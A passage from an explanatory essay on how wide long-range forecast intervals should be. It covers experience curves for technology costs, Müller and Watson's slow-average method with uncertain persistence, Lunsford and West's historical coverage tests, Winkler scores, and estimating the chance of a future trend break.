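Costs might depend on how much of a product people have made rather than on time. Wright's law, or the experience curve, is the observation that the cost of many products falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six proposed laws for predicting costs in hindcasts on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast best. Farmer and Lafond, describing the same results, consider it roughly tied with a simple exponential trend over time. They also found that a random walk with drift was more accurate on average than the lines Nagy and colleagues had fitted to cost levels, especially at short horizons.

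In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) worked out the error formula for Wright's law and tested it on 51 of the technologies. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate, the variance is again σ²(h + h²/T). The second term is smaller if past production growth varied a lot, because the forecaster has seen how costs respond to both slow and fast growth. It is larger if production grows faster than before. If production grows twice as fast, the term quadruples, because any error in the estimated response applies to twice as much growth.

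In the hindcasts, Lafond and colleagues applied Wright's law using the true future production, which a real forecaster would not know. Even with this advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than the time trend, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. The likely reason is that cumulative production rises almost steadily, so knowing it adds little to knowing the date. For DRAM memory chips, growth in cumulative production varied only about half as much from year to year as growth in production itself.

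This study is a somewhat fairer test of the error formula because Lafond and colleagues set the autocorrelation parameter to 0.19, the average estimate from the cost series, instead of choosing it to fit the forecast errors. The errors were still compatible with the model. However, when they fitted the parameter to the errors, they got about 0.4, and the value changed with the number of past years used and the longest horizon included. They take this as a sign that the growth rates are not quite stable or the model is wrong in some other way. They also warn that their data come from examples in the literature on experience curves, which probably favours technologies that follow such curves.

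### Later tests on energy technologies

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to past data on solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. For the first three, most later costs were inside the 95% intervals. Forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate, but their intervals were also wider because the record was short and volatile. These forecasts again used actual future production. Way and colleagues also collected 2,905 projections, from the large economic models that inform climate policy, of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall each year from 2010 to 2020. The average projection was 2.6% and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year.

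*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports a less favourable result. It compares forecasts made from several past dates for six energy technologies with their costs in 2019. Ranges from Wright's law and from time trends contained the outcome much more often than experts' ranges did, but all the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think that policy and market forces had probably changed the whole energy sector. One of them cautions, in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, that the study covers a single period and that energy technologies are correlated, so the six technologies provide much less than six independent tests. But a forecaster with several related series faces the same problem, because one common change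 can push all the outcomes to the same side of their forecasts.

### The assumption of a constant drift

The formula has no term for such a change. It assumes the same drift in the past and the future, so every past year counts as evidence about growth in every future year. Baumgärtner (2025), in *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, reports that no study had yet found a statistically significant departure from these cost curves, but expects one for onshore wind, where costs may soon reach a floor. With records this short, a test could easily miss a real change. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026), a study of space launch costs, reports a probable break, with costs falling more per doubling of experience since 2010 than before.

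Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks in the technology data, but those breaks affected their hindcast errors and therefore any value of θ chosen to match those errors. The corrected formula may therefore allow for breaks of the size and frequency found in those 53 cost series, but it does not allow for larger or more frequent breaks.

A forecaster who believes the present drift began only recently can use a smaller T. If the imaginary series entered its current era four years ago, and those four changes have the same average and scatter as the full 12, the 90% interval widens from ±2.3 to ±4.2. Using a smaller T accounts only for a past break. If growth halved to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year just after the last observation, the expected ten-year rise would be 3 orders of magnitude, below the original interval's lower limit of 3.7.

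## What if we cannot tell how persistent changes in growth are?

A ten-year forecast depends heavily on how long departures from average growth last, and a short record gives little evidence of this. A forecaster who assumes a single degree of persistence therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty.

Müller and Watson treat persistence as unknown, and this uncertainty widens the forecast interval. Their 2016 method forecasts average growth over the next h years, and multiplying by h gives the total rise.

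### Reducing the record to slow averages

The method first replaces the growth rates with their mean and about 12 weighted averages. The weights for average number j follow a cosine wave:

Xⱼ = (1/T) Σ √2 cos(jπ(t − ½)/T) × growth in year t

where Σ runs over the T years of the record.

The wave for j = 1 falls from a peak at the start of the record to a trough at the end, so X₁ is positive if growth was faster early on than later. The wave for j = 2 peaks at both ends and dips in the middle, so X₂ compares growth near the ends with growth in between. Wave j has a period of 2T/j, so waves with higher j pick up faster swings. For US data from 1947 to 2014, the 12 waves have periods ranging from 136 years down to about 11.

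In *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction*, an earlier version of the same paper, Mueller and Watson (2013) calculate that with 60 years of data, the uncertainty of a 30-year forecast depends almost entirely on swings longer than ten years, so little is lost by ignoring shorter ones.

The 12 averages roughly follow a normal distribution, even if the growth rates don't, because each average combines many separate shocks. This approximation also holds if the growth rate follows a random walk, since every average is then a differently weighted sum of the same shocks. It holds too if growth changes in steps, provided the steps are frequent enough that no single one dominates. That condition may not be met if the record has only one or two steps.

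### The interval when departures fade quickly

Suppose first that growth has no long-run persistence, so that departures from the average fade within a few years. The 12 averages are then independent and have equal variances. They contain no information about whether future growth will be above or below the mean, but they do show how large the slow swings are. The long-run standard deviation, the square root of the long-run variance, is estimated by

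s = √(T × (X₁² + X₂² + … + X₁₂²) / 12)

and the interval for average growth over the next h years is

mean ± t × s × √((1 + T/h)/T)

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom, one for each average. For a 90% interval it is 1.78.

This is the random-walk-with-drift formula in another form. The expression under the square root equals 1/h + 1/T, so multiplying the interval by h gives t × s × √(h + h²/T) for the total rise. The only differences are that s replaces the ordinary standard deviation σ and the degrees of freedom depend on the number of slow averages instead of the number of years.

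Müller and Watson apply the formula to US growth per head from 1901 to 1946, which averaged 1.86% a year with a long-run standard deviation of 8.54%. This gives a 67% interval of 0.1% to 3.7% for average growth over the next 46 years. Actual growth was 2.1%, near the middle of the interval, but so wide a range would have been little use. Growth became much less volatile after the war, and with the post-war long-run standard deviation of 2.6%, the interval would have been 1.3% to 2.4%. The method cannot anticipate such a large change in the size of the shocks, which could as easily have grown and made the interval too narrow.

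In the imaginary series, 12 yearly changes yield at most 11 cosine averages besides the mean. If we use all 11, s is the ordinary standard deviation of 0.3, and the interval is the same ±2.31 orders of magnitude as before. But the fastest of those cosine waves has a period of about two years, so it provides little information about changes over decades. Lunsford and West keep about one average for every six years of data, which would leave two. Even if these two also gave an s of 0.3, the larger multiplier for two degrees of freedom, 2.92, would widen the interval to ±3.8 before allowing for any persistence.

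### The persistence parameter d

Müller and Watson allow for different degrees of persistence by using fractional integration, which extends the long-memory parameter d beyond the range where the variance is stable. Departures from average growth fade quickly when d = 0 but never fade when d = 1, because the growth rate then follows a random walk in the long run.

Values in between describe departures that fade slowly. If d is 0.4, we can remove the long memory from a series by subtracting from each year's departure 0.4 of the departure one year earlier, 0.12 of the one two years earlier, 0.064 of the one three years earlier, and ever smaller fractions of those before. Only short-lived shocks remain. If d is 1, we subtract all of the previous year's departure and nothing from earlier years. Negative values of d mean that fast growth tends to give way to slow growth, which pulls the level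 of the series back towards a trend line.

Uncertainty builds up faster when d is larger. The typical total of future shocks grows roughly in proportion to h^(½ + d), where h is the forecast horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies that total by about 1.4 if d is 0, 2 if d is 0.5, and 2.8 if d is 1. In the imaginary series, raising d from 0 to 0.3 increases the standard deviation of the ten-year forecast error from 1.28 to about 2.1 orders of magnitude, once we correct for the slow swings that a short record hides.

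The value of d also affects the centre of the forecast. If d is 0, the best forecast is the average over the whole record. If d is positive, recent growth counts for more, because part of any recent departure from that average will continue. US growth was slow after the 2008 recession, so positive values of d lower the forecast made in 2014. Negative values raise the forecast above the historical average, because the economy would have to grow unusually fast to return to its earlier trend.

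### Why 12 numbers barely identify d

Persistence affects the relative sizes of the 12 averages. If d is 0, they should all be about equally large. If d is 1, slow waves should dominate, and Müller and Watson show in their 2019 chapter that the variance of Xⱼ is then proportional to 1/j². The first average would typically be 12 times as large as the twelfth. In general, the variance is roughly proportional to 1/j²ᵈ, so d can be estimated from how steeply the sizes decline.

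Twelve averages are too few to judge persistence well. If we treat them as independent, the standard error of d is about 0.28. An estimate of 0.3 would then be compatible with values from about −0.25 (mild reversion to a trend) to 0.85 (close to a random walk in the growth rate). With only two averages, as in the imaginary series, the standard error would be about 1.4, which is as wide as the entire range of values Müller and Watson consider, so we could learn nothing useful about d from the record.

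The evidence from US data varies by series. For growth per head, any d from −0.4 to 0.2 fits reasonably well, while values above 0.6 make the 12 averages at least 20 times less probable than d = 0 does. For inflation, the best-fitting value is 0.65, which makes the averages about ten times as probable as d = 0 does. The evidence is clearest for population growth, where d = 1 makes the averages over a thousand times as probable as d = 0 does. A record of this length is therefore enough to rule out extreme values of d, and sometimes to distinguish high persistence from low, but not to estimate d precisely enough to determine how wide an interval should be.

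### Averaging over the possible values

The Bayesian solution is to calculate a forecast for every plausible value of d and average the forecasts. Before seeing the data, Müller and Watson give equal weight to all values from −0.4 to 1 (the prior). They then multiply each value's weight by the probability of the observed averages under that value. For US growth per head, d = 0.6 ends up with about a twentieth of the weight of d = 0.

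For each d, the forecast is still a Student's t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom, but with its own centre and width. The final forecast is the weighted average of these distributions. Lunsford and West simplify the calculation by using only eight values of d, spaced 0.2 apart. The combined distribution need not be symmetric. For US growth per head, it has a longer tail on the low side because higher values of d both widen the forecast and move it towards the slow growth of recent years.

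A forecaster could instead skip the cosine averages and fit a similar fractional model directly to all the data. Müller and Watson list several objections in the 2013 version of their paper. A single d would have to describe both quarterly fluctuations and swings over decades, and the shocks themselves would have to be normal. The result would also depend on prior beliefs about the average growth rate and the size of the shocks. Using only slow averages deals with the first two problems, and Müller and Watson avoid the third by requiring that the interval shift or stretch with the data.

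Two objections also apply to their own Bayesian intervals. First, d may be too simple a description even of the slow swings. Second, a Bayesian interval has the stated coverage only on average over the prior. If the interval is too narrow for the true d, it doesn't help the forecaster that it would be too wide for other values.

### Enlarging the interval

When the forecast horizon is half the record length, a nominal 90% Bayesian interval can have as little as 81% coverage, and a nominal 67% interval as little as 55%. Coverage is lowest when growth follows a random walk, because the average still gives weight to lower values of d, which produce narrower forecasts. When growth has no persistence, coverage of the 90% interval rises to about 94%.

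Müller and Watson therefore enlarge the Bayesian interval until its coverage is at least 90% for every d from −0.4 to 1. Coverage can still fall to 84% if persistence takes a form that no value of d describes, so they add two parameters. One allows for growth rates that return to their average very slowly but at a steady pace, as in a first-order autoregression with ρ just below 1. The other allows for a mixture of short-lived noise and a slowly drifting average, as in the local-level model.

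The local-level model causes the most trouble because noise can hide the drift. Suppose the underlying growth rate in the imaginary series typically moves up or down by 0.1 orders of magnitude each year, plus larger yearly noise. The drift would account for only about a quarter of the variance in the 12 yearly changes, so we could easily miss it. But if we extended the average of 0.6 for ten years, the standard deviation of our forecast error would be about 2.9 instead of 1.28.

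Müller and Watson look for the way of widening the interval that adds the least length on average. They search numerically for the mixture of persistence patterns that makes coverage hardest to maintain, called the least favourable distribution. If the shortest interval with 90% coverage under this mixture also has 90% coverage for every individual pattern, no other method with that coverage can produce shorter intervals by their measure of average length. Most of the weight in the mixture falls on series where noise hides slow drift.

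They also require the enlarged interval to contain the whole Bayesian one. Without this condition, a method could have correct coverage over many repetitions and still give an unreasonably short or even empty interval for some records. These requirements often make the intervals wider than necessary. If d is drawn from the prior, the enlarged 90% intervals have 94% coverage.

The enlarged intervals also protect against some breaks in the average growth rate. Müller and Watson simulated 65-year series resembling US labour productivity growth, in which the average rate shifted about once a decade or about once in the whole period. Coverage of the Bayesian 90% intervals fell as low as 85%, but coverage of the enlarged intervals stayed between 90% and 94%. The simulated breaks were about as large as those in the post-war US economy, where productivity growth has moved about one percentage point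 above or below its 2.2% average for roughly a decade at a time. The result does not show how well the intervals would handle a break that triples the growth rate. Müller and Watson also acknowledge that a large enough break after the record ends can make any forecast fail.

### Prediction intervals for the United States

For US growth per head over the 25 years from 2014, the 90% Bayesian interval is 0.7% to 3.0% a year. Ignoring persistence gives almost the same range, 0.9% to 3.0%, which makes sense for a series with little sign of persistence. The enlarged interval is −0.3% to 3.0%. Only the lower limit changes, because the enlarged interval allows for the slow growth before 2014 to continue. At the Bayesian lower limit, incomes rise by about 19% over the 25 years, while at the enlarged interval's lower limit they fall by 7%.

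Enlarging the 67% interval for growth barely changes it, from 1.3%–2.6% to 1.2%–2.6%. Uncertainty about persistence mainly affects the tails. For this series, the enlargement matters little to a forecaster who needs only a rough central range, but it does matter to one worried about a bad outcome.

For inflation, persistence affects the central range as well. The 67% interval for the next 25 years is 0.3% to 4.8% a year, compared with 2.3% to 4.8% if persistence is ignored. The narrower range excludes the Federal Reserve's 2% target because it is centred on an average that includes the high inflation of the 1970s. Allowing for persistence gives more weight to the low inflation of recent years.

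The 90% interval for inflation runs from −1.8% to 6.5%. A decade of negative average inflation is plausible, since Japan had one from 2003 to 2013. Prices of inflation derivatives in 2011 implied a chance of about 15% that US prices would fall on average over the next decade, and 30% that inflation would average over 4%. Müller and Watson's ten-year forecast puts these chances at 11% and 28%. Derivative prices include a premium for risk, so they are not pure forecasts, but the agreement is some reassurance that the interval isn't far too wide.

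The table shows how the 90% intervals change with the forecast horizon, in per cent a year.

| Series | 10 years | 75 years | 75 years, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per head | 0.3 to 3.7 | 0.9 to 2.7 | −0.9 to 3.2 |
| Total factor productivity | −0.3 to 2.4 | −0.1 to 2.4 | −1.9 to 3.5 |
| Population | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.0 to 1.6 | −0.5 to 2.0 |
| Consumer prices | −1.2 to 6.0 | −3.1 to 7.9 | −5.8 to 9.8 |

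For GDP per head, the Bayesian interval for average growth is about half as wide at 75 years as at 10. The formula without persistence predicts almost exactly this narrowing, because good and bad years have longer to cancel. For population and prices, the intervals widen, because changes in growth that hardly fade have more time to move it away from its present rate. The range for the logarithm of GDP per head is still about four times as wide at 75 years as at 10, because average growth is multiplied by the number of years.

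The enlarged GDP interval at 75 years is more than twice as wide as the Bayesian one. At that horizon, the width depends mostly on how much the forecaster wants to guard against forms of persistence that 68 years of data can't rule out.

Müller and Watson also compare their results with the Congressional Budget Office's 75-year forecast of growth per head. The Office's 80% interval is close to their Bayesian one, but only because two errors in the Office's model happen to cancel. The model treats the average growth rate and the size of the shocks as known, which makes the interval too narrow. It also ignores the possibility that growth tends to return to a trend line, which makes the interval too wide.

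A longer record can widen an interval. With yearly data from 1901, the 25-year Bayesian interval for growth per head is −0.1% to 4.3%, nearly twice as wide as with post-war data alone. The extra years contain two world wars and the Depression, which raise the estimated size of slow swings in growth. This widens the interval by more than the additional data narrows it by reducing other errors. The forecaster has to judge whether the process that produced growth in those years will also produce future growth, because the formula can't determine this.

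### Why not use more than 12 averages?

Using 24 averages instead of 12 narrows the intervals only slightly. If there is no persistence, the extra averages only make the estimate of s more precise, which shortens a 90% interval by 3% on average. Even an unlimited number of averages would shorten it by only 5.8%, because 12 already give a fairly good estimate of s.

The gain from using more averages is larger when persistence is unknown, because they also help to estimate d. By the same rough calculation, going from 12 to 24 averages lowers the standard error of d from 0.28 to 0.18. The enlarged intervals become about 8% narrower on average, and going to 48 averages narrows them by another 5%. In the 14 series that Müller and Watson examined, the enlarged 67% intervals for 25 years ahead were 11% narrower with 24 averages than with 12.

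Using the 12 additional waves requires a stronger assumption. With 68 years of data, these waves have periods between about 6 and 11 years, so they overlap with ordinary business cycles. They help to estimate long-run persistence only if the same model describes both six-year and sixty-year swings. If booms and recessions fade quickly but the underlying growth rate drifts, the extra averages will make growth look less persistent than it is, and the interval will be too narrow. Müller and Watson don't think a gain of around 10% justifies this risk, and recommend using 12 waves by default.

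The number of averages used can still affect individual results. The 25-year Bayesian interval for growth per head is −0.1% to 2.7% with 6 averages and 0.9% to 3.0% with 24. Comparing a few choices takes little work, and if the intervals differ this much, their limits are less precise than they look.

### Simpler intervals

Müller and Watson's method needs a fair amount of numerical work, especially for the enlargement. The two methods by the statisticians Zhou, Xu and Wu that Chudý and colleagues adjusted are much simpler. One takes the historical mean plus or minus a normal multiplier times s/√h. Unlike Müller and Watson's formula, it leaves out 1/T, so it assumes the average growth rate is known. This matters little when the record is much longer than the forecast horizon, as in Zhou, Xu and Wu's simulations, which used 6,000 observations to forecast 168 ahead. The imaginary series is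 far too short for this method.

The other method uses the range of past rolling averages. In Chudý and colleagues' simulations, its 90% intervals contained the outcome only 48% of the time when the forecast horizon was half the record length, even for series with short memory. Their resampled version, which joins randomly chosen blocks of the record into artificial histories, raised this to 78%. It helped less for series with long memory, because joining unrelated blocks breaks up the long swings that matter most.

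Karmakar, Chudý and Wu (2021), in *Long-term prediction intervals with many covariates*, extend this approach to series that depend on other variables, such as electricity prices that depend on the weather. They suggest that resampling helps because the same block can appear more than once in an artificial history, which makes its averages more variable. They have not yet proved that the resampled intervals have the right coverage, even in very long records. Their method also requires forecasts of the other variables, which may be no easier than forecasting the series directly.

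For persistent series, Chudý and colleagues choose a value of d, remove that amount of persistence before resampling, and put it back afterwards. On daily financial data, the results were competitive with Müller and Watson's. But choosing d in advance brings back the problem that averaging over d was meant to solve. For US growth per head, they used d = 0.5, well above the range of −0.4 to 0.2 that best fits Müller and Watson's 12 averages. The resulting 90% interval for the next 25 years is −3.0% to 6.6% a year, about four times as wide as the Bayesian interval from the same post-war data.

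## Do long-range intervals contain the outcome as often as they claim?

To measure coverage, we need many long-range forecasts whose outcomes are already known, and few records are long enough to supply them. Lunsford and West had 136 series of roughly 150 years each, covering ten economic variables in 7 to 18 mostly rich countries per variable.

Lunsford and West took the first 48 years of each series and built 68% intervals for its average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. They then moved the forecast date forward one year at a time until the data ran out. For growth in GDP per head, the first forecasts used data from 1871 to 1918, and the last 50-year forecast was for 1971 to 2020. They ran the test twice, once with all the data up to each forecast date and once with only the latest 48 years. With 48 years of data, h/T is about 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 for the three horizons. The imaginary series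 has an h/T of 0.83, which falls between the values for the 25-year and 50-year horizons.

### Six models

The models differ mainly in how long departures from the average last:

- One model treats the years as independent. For a growth rate, this is the same random walk with drift that gave the imaginary series its interval of ±2.31.
- In a first-order autoregression, departures fade at a steady rate, which Lunsford and West estimated from each record.
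- In the random walk model, departures never fade, so the forecast is simply the latest value. Here the growth rate itself follows the random walk, not the logarithm of the quantity.
- The other three are versions of Müller and Watson's slow-average method. One assumes that departures fade quickly, one assumes that they never fade, and one leaves persistence open.

Lunsford and West also divided the variables into two groups. Six are roughly stationary, meaning they tend to return to a stable average: inflation, share returns, and growth in GDP per head, labour productivity, the money supply and population. The other four are so persistent that they may have no stable average. These are short-term and long-term interest rates, real exchange rates and the ratio of investment to GDP.

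### Results for roughly stationary series

The table gives median coverage for the first group. The last column compares the typical width of each model's 25-year intervals with the width when years are independent.

| Model | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | Relative width, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent years | 50% | 42% | 27% | 1.0 |
| Slow averages, departures fade quickly | 64% | 58% | 49% | 1.4 |
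| First-order autoregression | 70% | 66% | 54% | 1.5 |
| Slow averages, persistence left open | 73% | 67% | 58% | 1.7 |
| Slow averages, departures never fade | 77% | 86% | 92% | 5.8 |
| Random walk | 95% | 98% | 100% | 14.3 |

The first two models have identical central forecasts, but the second bases its intervals on slow swings instead of yearly changes. Its coverage is therefore higher only because its intervals are generally wider.

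Intervals from the autoregression and from the model that leaves persistence open contain close to 68% of outcomes at 10 and 25 years. Their extra width is about what we would expect, because if forecast errors are normal, an interval that contains 42% of outcomes must be made 1.8 times as wide to contain 68%. The random walk's intervals contain almost every outcome but are too wide to be of much use.

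These medians combine variables that behave differently. In the Lunsford and West appendix, treating years as independent gives 70% coverage for GDP growth at 25 years, as good as any other model, but 24% for population growth, which is much more persistent. A forecaster with good reason to think growth has little persistence can therefore use the simple formula at this horizon, but a short record rarely provides enough evidence for that.

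At 50 years, Lunsford and West do not consider any model well calibrated. For GDP growth, even the model that leaves persistence open has a median coverage of only 45%.

### Results for persistent series

The same assumptions give much lower coverage for interest rates, exchange rates and investment ratios.

| Model | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | Relative width, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
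| Independent years | 13% | 9% | 4% | 1.0 |
| Slow averages, departures fade quickly | 35% | 22% | 12% | 2.3 |
| First-order autoregression | 55% | 40% | 31% | 3.7 |
| Slow averages, persistence left open | 56% | 39% | 33% | 3.8 |
| Slow averages, departures never fade | 63% | 61% | 64% | 5.4 |
| Random walk | 70% | 72% | 78% | 6.5 |

Leaving persistence open is not enough here, because the model still gives some weight to low persistence.

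Lunsford and West judge the random walk reasonably well calibrated for this group at 10 and 25 years, but it can still be badly calibrated for a single variable. At 25 years, its median coverage is 72% for the group, but coverage is too high for real exchange rates, with a median of 82%, and far too low for long-term interest rates, with a median of 24%. The low figure is probably due to a change in the size of the shocks, since long-term rates moved much more in the later 20th century than in the decades on which the early forecasts relied.

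*Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2022), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, compares the models' intervals with the Social Security Administration's projections. For average long-term interest rates from 2021 to 2045, the Administration's low-cost and high-cost scenarios span 3.3% to 5.1%, while the models' 68% interval runs from −1.7% to 3.7%. For inflation, the official range is 1.8% to 3.0% and the models' interval is −0.4% to 5.1%. The Administration attaches no probability to its scenarios, so we can't say what coverage they should have. But intervals for long-term interest rates have usually been too narrow in the past, and the official range for those rates is a third as wide as the models' interval.

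### Trading width against misses

A forecaster can always raise coverage by widening the interval, so coverage alone can't show which method is best. Lunsford and West also use a score that the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972. For a 68% interval it is

Winkler score = width of the interval + 6.25 × distance from the outcome to the nearest limit

The second term is zero if the interval contains the outcome. The multiplier is 2 divided by 0.32, the share of outcomes that should fall outside the interval. Lower scores are better.

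For the imaginary series, the random walk with drift gives a 68% interval of 4.7 to 7.3 orders of magnitude for the ten-year rise. If the quantity rises by 6.5, the score is just the width, 2.6. If it rises by 8, the outcome is 0.7 above the interval and the score is 7.0. A wider interval from 4 to 8 would score 4 in both cases.

With this multiplier, forecasters get the best average score by reporting the interval they actually believe. Moving both limits outwards by a small amount adds twice that amount to the width, but reduces the penalty by 6.25 times the amount whenever the outcome lies outside. If 32% of outcomes lie outside, the average reduction is 0.32 × 6.25, or 2 times the amount, which exactly cancels the extra width. Widening the interval therefore improves the average score only if more than 32% of outcomes lie outside, and narrowing it helps only if fewer do.

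For the stationary series, the better-calibrated models did not score noticeably better. At 25 years, the median score relative to the model that treats years as independent was 0.99 for the autoregression and 1.02 for the model that does not assume a particular degree of persistence. Lunsford and West correctly conclude that a forecaster can get better coverage without a worse score, but the scores are also little reason to prefer these models.

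One explanation is that the score penalizes intervals only lightly for being too narrow. If errors are normal, an interval 55% as wide as it should be has 42% coverage, but its average score is only 11% worse than the correct interval's. Small differences in the accuracy of the central forecast can mask a gap of that size. The score penalizes extremely wide intervals much more heavily. For stationary series, the random walk's 25-year score was five times as high as that of the model with independent years.

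For persistent series at ten years, the random walk roughly halved the score, so its extra width was clearly worthwhile. At 50 years, the historical average was the most accurate central forecast by root mean square error in 59% of the samples for these series. But intervals around that average had a median coverage of 4% when the model treated years as independent, so an accurate central forecast doesn't show that the interval around it is wide enough.

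### How much data does the test contain?

Each GDP series provides 93 ten-year forecasts, but at most 10 of them don't overlap. It provides at most 4 non-overlapping 25-year forecasts and 2 50-year ones.

With so few forecasts, luck has a large effect on measured coverage. If a method with perfectly calibrated 68% intervals made ten independent forecasts for each series, coverage would be between 60% and 80% for the middle half of the series. The autoregression's range for stationary series was 61% to 80%. With four forecasts, the perfect method's range would be 50% to 75%, and the autoregression's was 53% to 78%. This comparison is approximate because the forecasts overlap, but the spread between series is no larger than we'd expect from a good method.

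In the 2021 version of the study, which covered five variables, Lunsford and West regretted that coverage was within ten points of 68% in only a minority of samples. A perfect method with ten independent forecasts per series would come that close slightly less than half the time.

Combining countries helps less than their number suggests, because they went through the same wars, Depression and 1970s inflation. This is a particular problem at 50 years, where the test has only two separate periods and most of the countries share them. The errors at 50 years are also mostly in one direction. For stationary series, 42% of 50-year outcomes were in the top fifth of the forecast distribution from the model that leaves persistence open, and 9% were in the bottom fifth. Both figures would be about 20% if the forecasts were well calibrated. At ten years they were 19% and 15%.

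Most of the 50-year periods include the decades after 1945, when growth and inflation in many of these countries were higher than in the records used for the early forecasts. A single shared change like this could explain much of the poor coverage, so we can't tell from this test whether 50-year intervals usually fail or whether they failed in one unusual century.

The shortage of data also explains why Lunsford and West tested 68% intervals instead of the usual 95%. A correct 95% interval misses once in 20 forecasts on average, so it has a 60% chance of no misses in ten. An interval with true coverage of only 85% has a 20% chance of the same result. With four forecasts, the chances are 81% and 52%, so the two intervals are very hard to tell apart. Misses are frequent enough to count at 68%, but good results at that level don't show that the tails of the forecast are right.

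The study appeared in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2026, and Lunsford and West reached the same conclusions for 10 and 25 years.

### Tests with simulated breaks

Simulation avoids the shortage of data because a computer can generate any number of histories, but the results depend on the process the researcher chooses. Müller and Watson's enlarged intervals performed well in simulations with modest breaks in average growth. Müller and Watson also simulated breaks in the size of the shocks. In both tests, the forecast horizon was half the record length.

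One simulation was modeled on the early 1980s, when the standard deviation of US growth fell by about 30%. The simulated shocks could become larger or smaller, while the average growth rate stayed the same. This hardly reduced coverage, and the 90% Bayesian intervals contained at least 92% of outcomes even before they were enlarged.

The results were worse for a process resembling US inflation, which combines short-lived noise with a drifting average. When the size of the drift's shocks changed over time, coverage of the 90% Bayesian intervals fell to between 73% and 79%. Enlarging the intervals raised coverage to between 79% and 87%, still below 90%. In the same simulations, the enlarged 67% intervals contained 65% to 68% of outcomes, so the enlarged intervals were accurate near the centre of the distribution but not in the tails.

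### Tests on daily financial data

Müller and Watson also looked for real data with many separate forecast periods. Since the ratio h/T determines whether a forecast is long-range, they used 260 days of financial data to forecast the average over the next 130 days, then moved forward one day and repeated the process. The forecasts covered 178 separate periods for US share returns from 1926 to 2014, and 115 for the three-month Treasury bill rate from 1954 to 2014.

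The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals contained the outcome. Squared returns measure how volatile share prices were.

| Daily series | No persistence | Bayesian | Enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share returns | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Squared share returns | 69% | 84% | 88% |
| Treasury bill rate | 24% | 73% | 85% |

For share returns, which have almost no persistence, all three methods work. For the Treasury bill rate, an interval that assumes no persistence fails badly. It is centred on the average rate over the past 260 days, but by the forecast date the rate may have moved far from that average, and it has little tendency to return.

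If a method's 90% intervals were correct, its measured coverage over 115 independent forecasts would typically differ from 90% by about 3 percentage points. Luck therefore can't explain coverage of 24% or 73%, though it might explain 85%.

Few growth rates are as persistent as a daily interest rate, so 24% is close to a worst case for an economic trend. The test also has the right ratio of forecast horizon to record length, but 65 years of economic growth may contain more or fewer breaks than 260 days of interest rates.

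### Was the 1946 interval too wide?

Müller and Watson's 1946 forecast of US growth per head had a 67% interval of 0.1% to 3.7% a year. The outcome, 2.1%, was well inside it, but they call the interval implausibly wide given how stable growth has been since. Using the post-war size of shocks would have narrowed it to 1.3% to 2.4%.

The outcome is weak evidence that the interval was too wide. It was 0.24 percentage points from the central forecast, but about one outcome in ten would be at least that close even if the interval had the right width. The fall in the standard deviation of yearly growth, from 7.8% before 1947 to 2.4% afterwards, is better evidence, but nobody could have measured it in 1946.

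Müller and Watson note that many forecasters at the time expected a return to the growth patterns of the 1930s, while others expected rapid growth. An interval that allowed for both was easier to defend then than it is now.

The Winkler score for a 67% interval is its width plus about 6.1 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, so lower scores are better. Given the actual outcome, the wide interval scores 3.6 and the narrow one 1.1. But the narrow interval would have scored worse than the wide one if growth had averaged less than about 0.9% or more than about 2.8%, and a forecaster in 1946 had no good reason to rule out either.

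The wide interval was therefore reasonable for someone who expected the shocks of the previous 46 years to continue. That expectation is itself open to question, since those years included two world wars and the Depression. Müller and Watson's simulations don't show whether it was reasonable, because the simulated changes in volatility were smaller and could go in either direction, whereas the actual change was one large fall. Müller and Watson suggest modelling large changes in volatility explicitly when these may be predictable. In 1946 this would have meant giving some weight to a calmer future and some to a repeat of the past, but the record contained little evidence on how to divide the weight.

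## How likely is the present trend to end before the target date?

None of these intervals accounts for a break, meaning a large change in growth, after the last observation. To allow for one, a forecaster needs the probability that a break will occur before the target date. If breaks occur at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of none in the next h years is e^(−λh). With an average of one break every 35 years, the chance of at least one within ten years is 25%. But λ is unknown, and a record with two or three eras gives only a rough estimate of it.

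### From past breaks to a future probability

Laplace's rule of succession is the classic way to estimate the chance of a rare event. If the event has happened in S of T trials, its estimated chance in the next trial is (S + 1)/(T + 2). After ten years without a break in the trend, the chance of one next year would be 1/12.

Laplace's rule applies to separate trials, so a forecaster who uses it for a period of time must choose how long each trial lasts. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If a trial is a decade, the rule gives a 67% chance of no earthquake in the next decade. If a trial is a year, the chance is 52%, and it approaches 50% as the trials get shorter.

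The answers differ because each choice of trial implies a different prior for λ. Sevilla and Erdil look for a prior that does not depend on the unit of time, and find that its density must be proportional to 1/λ. This scale-free prior gives equal weight to every doubling of the rate, so a rate between one and two breaks a century is as plausible as a rate between one and two breaks a year.

The probability of k breaks in T years is proportional to λᵏe^(−λT). Multiplying by the prior gives each rate a weight of λᵏ⁻¹e^(−λT). To find the chance of no break in the next h years, we average e^(−λh) over these weights:

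∫ λᵏ⁻¹e^(−λ(T + h)) dλ / ∫ λᵏ⁻¹e^(−λT) dλ

The upper integral is proportional to 1/(T + h)ᵏ and the lower one to 1/Tᵏ, with the same constant, so

chance of no break in the next h years = (T/(T + h))ᵏ

If a trend has broken twice in 70 years, the chance of no break in the next ten is (70/80)², or 0.77, so the chance of a break is 23%. This is slightly less than the 25% for a known rate of two breaks per 70 years, because the true rate may be much lower.

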